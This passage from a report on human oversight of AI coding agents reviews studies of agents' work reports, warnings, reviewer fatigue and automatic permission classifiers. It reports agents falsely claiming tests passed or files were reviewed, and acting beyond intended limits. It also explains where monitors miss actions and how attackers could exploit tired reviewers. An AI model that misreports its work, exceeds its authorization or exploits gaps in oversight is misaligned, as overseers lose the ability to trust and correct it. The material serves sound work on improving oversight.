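A larger study could settle some of this. Researchers would need roughly 38 caught errors per interface to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of −0.65 on time. At the catch rate in this study, that would take about 70 wrong answers per interface, or 35 participants who each judged two wrong answers with each interface.

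Twelve participants are enough to reveal common problems during design, so the studies are good evidence that ticks and sensible-looking steps can mislead people. But the studies can't show how often this happens. Participants at a technology company may also be better than most people at checking an agent's work.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Many people read only the agent's closing report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans and reports with what the agents did in 5,851 coding sessions. It took the actions from records written by the surrounding software, not the agents.

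A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9 percent of the actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A report has to leave out some actions to be shorter than the log, but a reader can't tell from the report whether the missing actions were routine or included something harmful.

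Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that agents abandoned about 28 percent of their planned steps. When agents departed from the plan, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the actions. To measure this, the researchers turned the plan (P), the log (L) and the report (R) into sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running. They then calculated

C(R, P) − C(R, L)

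where C is the share of the report's sequence that also appears, in the same order, in the other sequence. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, and then reports all three actions. The whole report matches the plan and two thirds of it matches the log, so the result is one third. A positive result means that the report is closer to the plan.

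The result was higher when the agent departed further from its plan (correlation 0.55). Part of this correlation is built into the measure. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The tendency may therefore be weaker than the correlation suggests, but the finding is still a reason to be cautious about reports from sessions in which the agent departed from its plan.

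### How often the reports are wrong

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give examples of false reports. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported creating a pull request, but its log contained no command that would have done so. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also give a rate of 35.3 percent for unsupported claims, but they draw no conclusions from this figure, which relies on a language model whose judgments agreed poorly with a person's.

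Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They annotated 435 reports from the same collection of sessions by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37 percent). The sessions came from public projects, and developers had agreed to share them, so the rate could be different inside companies.

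They separately examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69 percent of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository, so the pull request its user cared about was unchanged. Another counted 14 open to-do items when there were 10, much like the agent that miscounted the items in the cart.

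The merging and the tests were real, which makes such a report more convincing. A developer who confirmed that the tests had passed would still not know that the changes had gone to the wrong place. (Passing tests can also hide silent defects in the code.)

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a simpler claim, that an agent had reviewed every file it was given. They asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, then checked the logs to see which files the agents had looked at. A file counted as looked at if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it. Even by this standard, agents missed at least one file in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review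 missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

In these runs, the report contradicted an accurate log. A person could find the error by comparing the list of files with the log, but software can do this more easily and show "3 of 20 files not opened" above the report. Checking harder claims takes more judgment. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses a language model to compare each claim with the log. It caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. They haven't tested whether seeing the alarms helps people make better decisions.

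Reports that admit a problem may need less checking. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, the record contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with little time should check claims of success first.

Users sometimes discover that an agent has misreported its own actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures that users described, includes 679 such cases (10.3 percent). In one, the agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one. The count can't include false reports that users haven't discovered.

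### Who reads the log during a run

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely followed the log while an agent was working, and most never looked for the agent's reasoning. Those who looked at the log usually skimmed it.

One likely reason is that developers gave agents small tasks. For production software, a task typically took less than a minute or so, and it was easier to wait for the result. Developers also relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Some noticed a problem and tried to correct the agent partway through, but found that this did not work well. One developer would stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

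After a run, several developers treated the plan as a record of what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan", one said, adding that what the agent did in between didn't matter. This is risky if agents abandon more than a quarter of their planned steps. Another developer checked that the agent's work matched its stated reasoning and its summary of the changes. This check can reveal a contradiction, but an agent that misunderstood the task could still give a consistent account of the wrong work.

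One more cautious developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how it worked.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all of them used agents regularly, so their habits may not be typical. The interviews also covered mostly short tasks. Longer tasks give people more time to intervene, but they also produce longer logs and give people more reason to do something else while the agent works. In the first Magentic-UI study, 8 of the 12 participants said they wanted to leave the agent running and come back later.

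People can miss an agent's assumptions while they are away. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the ticket price. Only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the time.

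## Warnings shown while an agent misleads its user

Many people look closely at an agent's work only when something prompts them to, and a warning is the most obvious prompt. In a February 2026 study, 303 people worked with agents that researchers had tampered with to give misleading results. Each person did three of nine tasks, which included writing job applications, choosing a candidate, preparing a medical report and comparing travel options. The participants didn't know what the researchers were testing. Most used language models frequently or every day, and 39 percent worked in IT.

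Each person saw one of three warnings. The first was a notice at the start of the session, much like a cookie banner. The second was a small icon and reminder beside every response. The third was a dialog that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output. The person had to acknowledge the dialog before the work could continue.

The researchers later asked people whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. To count as identifying the problem, people also had to describe correctly how the agent had gone wrong. For example, someone who saw that a price was too high but couldn't explain why counted only as noticing.

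### Two sets of group sizes

The paper's methods section describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its table of results lists 183, 60 and 60. Only the second set fits the published rates, and the rates must be shares of tasks, since 8.6 percent of 183 people would be 15.7 people. Each person did three tasks, so the published rates of 8.6, 20.0 and 25.0 percent match 47 of 549 tasks, 36 of 180 and 45 of 180. With 103 people, no whole number of people or tasks gives 20.0 percent.

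The rates are therefore shares of tasks, although the paper's summary describes 8.6 percent as a share of participants. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28 percent) noticed something in at least one task.

| | Notice at the start | Reminder beside each response | Interrupting dialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, according to the methods | 101 | 103 | 99 |
| People, according to the results | 183 | 60 | 60 |
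| Noticed something wrong | 47 of 549 tasks (8.6%) | 36 of 180 tasks (20.0%) | 45 of 180 tasks (25.0%) |
| Correctly identified the problem | 2.7% | Not stated | 17.2% |

The paper doesn't explain why the group sizes differ. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the researchers recruited some groups separately, or moved people between them, part of the difference between warnings could come from who was in each group.

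One passage calls the figures in the last row, 2.7 and 17.2 percent, "perception" rates, but the paper's conclusion gives 2.7 percent as the share who correctly identified the problem. The 17.2 percent must be the matching figure for people shown the dialog, since they noticed something in 25.0 percent of tasks.

### What the warnings achieved

People noticed problems more than twice as often with the reminder as with the notice. If all answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from 5 to 18 percentage points. The true interval is wider because some people noticed problems repeatedly, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The dialog's further gain of 5 points is much less certain (−4 to 14), so the study doesn't show that interrupting people works better than reminding them.

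The study also doesn't show whether the warning at the start had any effect, because every group received some warning. Only 24 percent of people noticed the warning at the start, so the 8.6 percent may be close to what people would catch without any warning.

Every task had misleading results, so there is no measure of false alarms, and the warnings may only have made people more willing to call something odd. When people who saw the notice sensed something wrong, they identified it about a third of the time, compared with about two thirds for people who saw the dialog. This difference suggests some real improvement, since people who are only vaguely suspicious usually can't describe the problem. But the dialog may have given people part of the answer.

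The researchers already knew which results were misleading, whereas real software would have to detect them before showing the dialog. Even with this advantage, people who had the dialog reported nothing unusual in three out of four tasks.

A much larger experiment gives another reason to doubt constant reminders. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust (by 0.18 standard deviations on one measure), but they were about as sure they were right as people who saw no banner. The experiment can't rule out a small effect on how sure people were, and flattery may be harder to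 resist than a wrong price. Still, people can accept a warning about a system and keep following its advice.

### Attention, warnings and trust

Some participants were too absorbed in the task to notice a warning. One IT professional reported seeing no alerts because "I was more focused on solving problems". Others checked the first few results and trusted the rest.

Users can also focus only on what the agent is doing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) watched people supervise an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones". The display showed the agent's plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they often missed an action while switching between the two.

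It is harder to establish that trust in how the agent works affects whether people notice problems. The 303 participants noticed problems in 23 percent of tasks where they reported low trust in the result, and in 7 percent where they reported higher trust. But they rated their trust after seeing the result, so noticing a problem could have lowered it. Their trust before the tasks is better evidence, but the results are mixed. Participants who noticed a problem at least once had started with slightly lower trust (3.68 compared with 3.96 out of 5), while another analysis in the paper found practically no difference in detection between people who started with low and high trust.

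The researchers also conclude that people know which tasks are risky but don't act more carefully. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious, yet noticed only 7.3 percent of its problems. But in the published example of the questionnaire, the question that asks for this rating also reveals the tampering. Participants may have recognized the danger only when they read that question, so the ratings don't show that they knew about it while they worked.

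### Whether experts do worse

According to the paper, people with technical expertise did worse than other users, because they judged the quality of the agent's work and took its way of working for granted. The 119 IT professionals did notice less with each warning:

| | IT professionals | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%) | 33 of 342 tasks (9.6%) |
| Reminder beside each response | 16 of 87 tasks (18.4%) | 20 of 93 tasks (21.5%) |
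| Interrupting dialog | 14 of 63 tasks (22.2%) | 31 of 117 tasks (26.5%) |

When the three comparisons are combined, professionals did about 3 percentage points worse, with a confidence interval from −1 to 7 even if all answers were independent. This evidence is too weak to show that professionals do worse in general, but it makes a large advantage for them unlikely, which matters to a company that relies on skilled staff to catch tampering.

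The paper finds the strongest effect in two tasks about code, but few people did them. The percentages fit 22 professionals and 37 other users. In one task, none of the professionals noticed the problem, compared with 3 of the others. Chance alone would put all 3 in the larger group about one time in four. In the other task, 2 of the 22 professionals and 5 of the 37 others noticed, so the rates would have been about equal if one more professional had noticed. The researchers had also recommended these tasks to people with more than three years of coding experience, so some of the "other users" may have been skilled programmers.

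Detection rates differed more clearly by education, at 4.6 percent for people with a master's degree or doctorate and 10.7 percent for everyone else. These rates imply 75 detections instead of the 128 in the main results, so "detection" here probably means something stricter than noticing. The rates also combine all three warnings. If a larger share of the highly educated group happened to get the weakest warning, that group would have done worse even if education had no effect. An advanced degree also doesn't imply expertise in travel bookings.

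Other studies suggest, by contrast, that expertise helps people catch an AI's errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with a coding agent, beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. However, the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Prior experience with agents made no detectable difference. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online made tutoring decisions. When both groups saw a wrong AI suggestion without an explanation, 66 percent of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 76 percent of the online recruits' answers. With a written explanation alone, the groups did not clearly differ.

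Skill may help people find a mistake in the work, such as a wrong comparison sign, without helping them recognize that someone has interfered with the agent. That would explain why the studies' results differ, though none of the studies tested it.

### Warnings that people can act on

The interrupting dialog helped far more in some tasks than in others. For cover letters, people noticed a problem 40 percent of the time with the dialog and 6.3 percent with the notice. For web searches, the figures were 50 and 9.8 percent. For travel planning and email, people noticed a problem only 15 percent of the time with the dialog, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 percent with the notice.

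The researchers attribute this to the effort of checking the agent's work. A person can reread a letter in a minute, while checking an itinerary means looking up each option. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results and didn't test it by making the same letter or itinerary easier or harder to check. The misleading letters may simply have looked stranger than the misleading itineraries. The dialog's figures also come from only about 20 people per task.

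*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people using AI for advice and other tasks. Links to sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they made checking easier. Explanations could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. In one study, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students followed its diagnoses. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better.

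For an agent comparing travel prices, "Check the agent's work" is a poor warning because it doesn't tell the user what to check. A better one is "The agent's price for the second ride differs from the company's own site", with a link to that site so the user can check quickly. But the user would still have to open the link, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gives little reason to assume that people will. It cites a study in which people answering medical questions checked facts less, and did worse, when they had help from an AI.

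### Warnings that raised trust

Some people trusted the agents more because of the warnings, which they took as a sign that somebody was looking after them. Among those who missed the problems, people with the reminder or the dialog often reported larger increases in trust than people with the notice. One person said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

This comparison leaves out everyone who noticed a problem. A stronger warning probably makes the most suspicious people notice the problem, which removes them from the comparison. Those who remain would be more trusting on average even if the warning had changed nobody's trust. The participants' comments suggest that some of the effect is real but don't show how large it is.

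The banner in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues lowered trust, perhaps because it described a specific fault in the chatbot. A general safety alert is easier to mistake for a safety feature. A designer could test for this mistake by asking participants what they think the software has already checked. Participants who believe it has examined every result have little reason to examine the results themselves.

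### Learning from a failure

More than 90 percent of the people who noticed a problem with the reminder or the dialog said they would be more cautious with agents in future. The researchers therefore propose training people with simulated attacks, much as pilots practise emergencies. But the people who said they would be more cautious may not act on it, and those who missed every problem need the training most.

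People who had experienced or heard of problems with AI before the study, or weren't sure whether they had, detected more (9.5 percent compared with 5.0 percent). They may have learned from the experience, or they may already have been more likely to notice mistakes.

One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist, and said this "snapped me out of it". In their experiment, programmers caught about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure as before one, which gives little sign that the effect of such moments lasts. The programmers improved more after seeing which of their own solutions had failed, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Showing people what they missed might therefore be better training than showing them an agent failing in an obvious way.

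### Noticing a problem and refusing an action

After the 303 participants judged results, the researchers asked them what they had noticed. The researchers did not measure whether anyone would have refused an action, so the 91.4 percent figure is not a rate of unsafe approvals.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which studies often treat as one. A person can doubt an agent's email and still let it go out because the deadline is close. Another can notice the problem only on rereading the email, when it is too late to refuse it. Asking people whether they had doubts may also prompt a doubt they never had while working.

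The error can go the other way too. Someone who noticed nothing odd in a travel comparison might still refuse to pay when a dialog shows the price. In the study by Tang and colleagues, people supervising an agent avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than people working alone. Nobody in either group fell for four of the others, and supervisors did worse on the remaining two. Yet supervisors were less likely to say they had noticed a manipulation, answering "no" 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people working alone. Many had stopped the agent for another reason, such as its failure to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a manipulation they hadn't noticed.

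## Reducing the number of approvals a person must give

A warning gives a busy person one more thing to read. Agents can also ask for approval less often, which might leave people more attention for the remaining requests. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that asking too often can make an agent less safe. A person who answers 500 requests a day may approve a dangerous one out of habit, without reading it as they might if they had only five to answer.

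### A reviewer who tires

In Turan's model, a program called a guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the rest. Actions below a threshold run without review, and the others go to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C requests and then gets worse. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous one is

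r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions by the fiftieth request and a fifth from the sixty-fifth onward.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, chosen to include many hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The last two groups count as dangerous.

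| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard sends too few actions, dangerous ones run without review. If it sends too many, the reviewer is tired when they arrive.

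No human reviewers took part. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded, and measured how far they agreed about which actions were risky. Their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe while the cautious one called 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that.

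The percentages in the table don't apply to ordinary work either, because two thirds of the 125 actions count as dangerous, including the 52 that a person might rightly have approved. When harmful actions are rare, the safest share of actions to send for review is probably far below 64 percent. The model also overstates how well a fresh reviewer performs. Its fresh reviewer never misses anything, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

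An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious request among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with C at 25, a guard that sends 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer lets the attack succeed 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sends 26 percent keeps the success rate at zero until about 100 harmless actions. But the simulation assumes the guard always sends the malicious request to the reviewer, and a guard with a higher threshold is more likely to let such a request run without review.

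### An illustration with less attentive reviewers

The catch rates of Anthropic's testers allow a rough calculation with less attentive reviewers. Suppose an agent prompts only for its n riskiest actions. Let h(n) be the share of all harmful actions among them, and c(n) the reviewer's catch rate:

h(n) = 1 − exp(−n/20)

c(n) = 0.17 exp(−0.0245n)

The first formula is invented. The second starts at the testers' early catch rate of 17 percent and falls to their later rate of 5 percent after 50 prompts. Multiplying the two gives the share of all harmful actions that the reviewer stops.

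| Prompts sent (n) | Harmful actions among them | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| 22 | 67% | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| 50 | 92% | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The best number of prompts is about 22. Sending 100 covers nearly every harmful action but stops fewer than a quarter as many.

The calculation is pessimistic because it applies the end-of-session catch rate to every prompt. If harmful requests arrive at random points in the session, the share stopped peaks at 9.4 percent with about 36 prompts and is still 6.3 percent with 100. If the riskiest requests arrived first, the share stopped would keep rising toward 11 percent as prompts were added. But an agent's requests arrive in the order of its work, so a designer can't arrange for the dangerous ones to come first.

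In all three versions, the reviewer stops fewer than one in eight harmful actions. Asking for approval less often would therefore help only a little unless something else checks the actions the reviewer no longer sees.

### What auto mode checks

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier does most of that checking. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation as of November 2026, describes the order in which the software decides about each action:

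1. The user's stored rules to allow, ask or deny usually apply first.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder need no review, apart from exceptions such as protected files.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network access.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another way.

Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules. If a developer once chose "don't ask again for python3", that rule applies again only after they leave the mode.

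By default, the classifier blocks commands such as `git clean -fd`, which is similar to the command that would have deleted the web shop's passwords. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software also runs `git status` to show the classifier what could be lost. But an ordinary status report omits files that Git is configured to ignore, such as the password file, so it might not list anything worth protecting.

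The script `check-deps.py` is a harder case. When Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, it leaves out the contents of files and web pages so that hostile text in them can't influence the decision. The classifier may therefore have to judge a script by its name, as a hurried developer does.

The classifier also considers limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when the software shortens a long session. Yue believed this had happened to her instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

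If the classifier blocks an action three times in a row, or 20 times in total, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on. In automated runs with nobody to approve actions, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans on August 14, 2026. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, though users and administrators can choose another mode. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

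*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Even these satisfied customers make exceptions. One engineer switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and another has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

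### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. By these grades, 6.3 percent of the manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

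These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose 6 of every 1,000 sessions in each mode contain serious harm, and the systems flag all 6. If the systems flag 95 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands trigger flags, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions flagged in either mode.

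Users also chose between manual and auto mode themselves. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and one of Vorwerck's engineers does so. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because the work is more dangerous. The bias could also run the other way, because auto mode sessions may last longer and give the agent more chances to do harm.

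The grading adds uncertainty because Anthropic doesn't report comparing the model's grades with people's, and it's hard to judge how explicitly someone asked for an action when the request was vague. The figures also don't show that anyone approved the harmful actions at a prompt, because allow rules let some actions run without a prompt in manual mode. The result is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but doesn't establish how much, if any, it prevented.

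### Tests with limits that nobody stated

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested auto mode on a harder problem, in which the user's goal is clear but its limits are not. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up files and code branches. Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the actions that exceeded the intended limits (95 percent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4).

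One reason was that 36.8 percent of the actions that changed something were edits to files in the project folder, which never reached the classifier. When the usual cleanup command was missing, agents often edited the underlying records instead, with the same effect. Even among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3 percent of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the legitimate ones.

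In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code.

| | Excessive actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

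None of the three products blocked excessive actions significantly more often than legitimate ones. The figures can't be used to rank the products, because each one judged the actions of its own agent. The decisions also varied between runs. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 Claude Code actions, 10 were approved in one run and 16 in another.

In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range. The test's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no reviewer could know these rules without knowing what the user had in mind.

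Yang and colleagues therefore added one sentence to each request to state its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. On the same recorded actions, the share of excessive actions approved fell from 67 to 8 percent for Claude Code, from 92 to between 20 and 26 percent for Codex, and from 80 to 20 percent for Qwen Code. The products also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no excessive actions.

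Using a stronger model as the checker did not help in the same way. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code approved 1 of the 24 excessive actions, but only because the model refused to do the second stage of the review and the software treats a refusal as a block. In another test, Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

The user knows whose files they meant, and a better model can't replace that knowledge. Asking about it once, at the start, could prevent more harm than asking about every deletion. However, the sentences in the experiment came from the answer key and were complete by design. Real users would have to think of the right limits themselves and might forget one.

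Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks that hide instructions in web pages and other material. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of its three models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09 percent when the same models ran with no permission checks. The result is therefore mostly due to the models themselves, and the test had almost no room to show any benefit from auto mode.

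### How Codex reviews actions

Codex relies more on its sandbox. With its Auto-review setting, a second agent decides whether to approve an action only when the first asks to go beyond the sandbox, for example to use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with figures from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the reviewer examined the other 720. It approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

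According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation from May 2026, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the results of those calls. It can also look up missing information. It therefore has more evidence than Claude Code's classifier about what a command will affect, but it is also more exposed to hostile text. OpenAI stated elsewhere in its documentation that the user was still the default reviewer at that time, so people had to choose Auto-review.

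OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, yet it blocked only 6 of 84 excessive actions in the test by Yang and colleagues. Unstated limits explain much, but not all, of the gap. The reviewer rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says it can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones with enough authorization. In a run with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorized but still approved 16 of them, usually commenting that the effect was small or reversible. A user who has said "only my files" would probably expect that limit to apply even to a small deletion.

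### Choosing when to confirm

A designer can also place confirmations at chosen points within a task, an approach that Zhou and colleagues studied with 48 participants. Frequent checks take time, but a late check means repeating more work if something went wrong early on.

As an illustration, suppose an agent's task has 20 steps of one minute each. Each step has a 2 percent chance of an error that spoils everything after it, and a check takes 15 seconds and always finds the error. If k is the time for a check, p the chance of an error and t the time per step, checking after every m steps adds roughly this much time per step:

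k/m + pt(m + 1)/2

The first part is the time spent checking, and the second is the time spent redoing work. Their sum is smallest when m is the square root of 2k/(pt), which is 5 here. Checking every five steps adds about 2.2 minutes to the task, compared with 5.4 minutes for checking every step and 4.5 for checking only at the end.

This approach suits mistakes that only waste time, such as a wrong filter in a product search. If step 7 sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file, a check after step 10 is too late, so step 7 needs its own confirmation beforehand, whatever the schedule. The formula also assumes that people find every error, but they would be less likely to do so if they had to check five steps in 15 seconds.

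### Predicting what the user would choose

Software can predict a person's answer instead of asking for it. Wu, Yang and colleagues trained a system on the answers from their data-sharing survey to predict each person's choices. It gives a language model some of the person's earlier decisions as examples and combines this with the choices of people who answered similarly.

The system predicted 85.1 percent of users' decisions correctly. Without any earlier decisions from the user, it predicted 66.9 percent correctly, and decisions from just one to four earlier tasks greatly improved its accuracy. When it answered only if confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but it left at least a quarter of the decisions to the user.

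Overall accuracy can hide a tendency to approve everything. A system that always predicted "yes" for Claude Code's prompts would be 97 percent accurate but would stop nothing. The system for sharing data did better. Its published recall (85.2 percent) and precision (92.8 percent) imply that it would withhold about 15 percent of the items people wanted to share, and share about 15 percent of the items they wanted to keep private.

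A system that perfectly predicted people's decisions would repeat their mistakes. Many participants agreed to share data only because they wrongly thought the task required it, and a system that learned from them would keep sharing it without asking. People who are prompted each time at least have further chances to notice the mistake. Predictions therefore seem better suited to personal preferences, such as which entertainment apps may see a person's viewing history, than to detecting harmful actions.

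### Use errors that remain

Auto mode rarely asks its users for approval, but when it resumes prompting after repeated blocks, the request is much more likely to be harmful than an ordinary one. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier blocks 89 percent of harmful actions and 0.4 percent of harmless ones (roughly the rates Anthropic reported in two separate tests), then about 18 percent of blocked actions are harmful. A developer who has approved thousands of harmless requests may approve this one too, especially if the agent has been stuck for an hour.

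The design makes that error worse, because a single "yes" both runs the action and returns the session to auto mode. Codex separates the two decisions. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. A prompt after a block could also show prominently that the automatic check refused the action, and why. In most sessions, Claude Code gives the agent only the name of the rule that applied, such as "Data Exfiltration", but a user would need to know what data was being sent and where.

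People can also mistake the active mode. Someone who learned Claude Code when it asked before every command may start in auto mode after an update. In a terminal, a notice appears once, and after that only the status bar shows the mode. Pressing Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but it approves the plan when the agent has presented one. A developer who tries to change modes before reading the plan could accidentally approve it and start the agent working.

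Even experienced users may misjudge what a mode does. Vorwerck describes an engineer who switches to "accept edits" for sensitive work and verifies each action by hand. According to Anthropic's documentation, that mode lets the agent edit, move and delete files in the project folder without asking. The engineer would still have to approve most commands to cloud services, but would not be asked about every action.

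A person who is mistaken about which mode an agent is in can lose files. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of reports that Codex had deleted users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deletions occurred most often when people had given the agent full access without the sandbox or Auto-review. Some of them probably chose this knowingly, but a person who believed that either protection was on would have had no reason to watch the agent.

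Finally, users may assume that the software has checked everything the agent did. Claude Code's classifier doesn't review ordinary edits in the project folder, and Codex's reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox. In the web shop, an agent could remove a failing test or change a price, and neither would check the edit. A summary such as "14 commands reviewed, 23 file edits not reviewed" would show the developer that they still need to read the diff.

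## Designing a validation test for an approval dialog

After a company redesigns its approval dialog and reduces the number of prompts, it still has to find out whether people using the finished product stop harmful actions. Device makers answer a similar question at the end of development with a summative evaluation, also called validation testing. Unlike a formative test, it uses the design that will go on sale, and it shows whether the intended users can perform the critical tasks safely.

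### How device makers run the final test

In a validation test that follows FDA's guidance, participants represent the real users, perform every critical task, and use the final version of the interface, under conditions realistic enough for the results to apply to ordinary use. The manufacturer's employees normally can't take part. The guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so a test of a device for both nurses and patients would have at least 30 participants.

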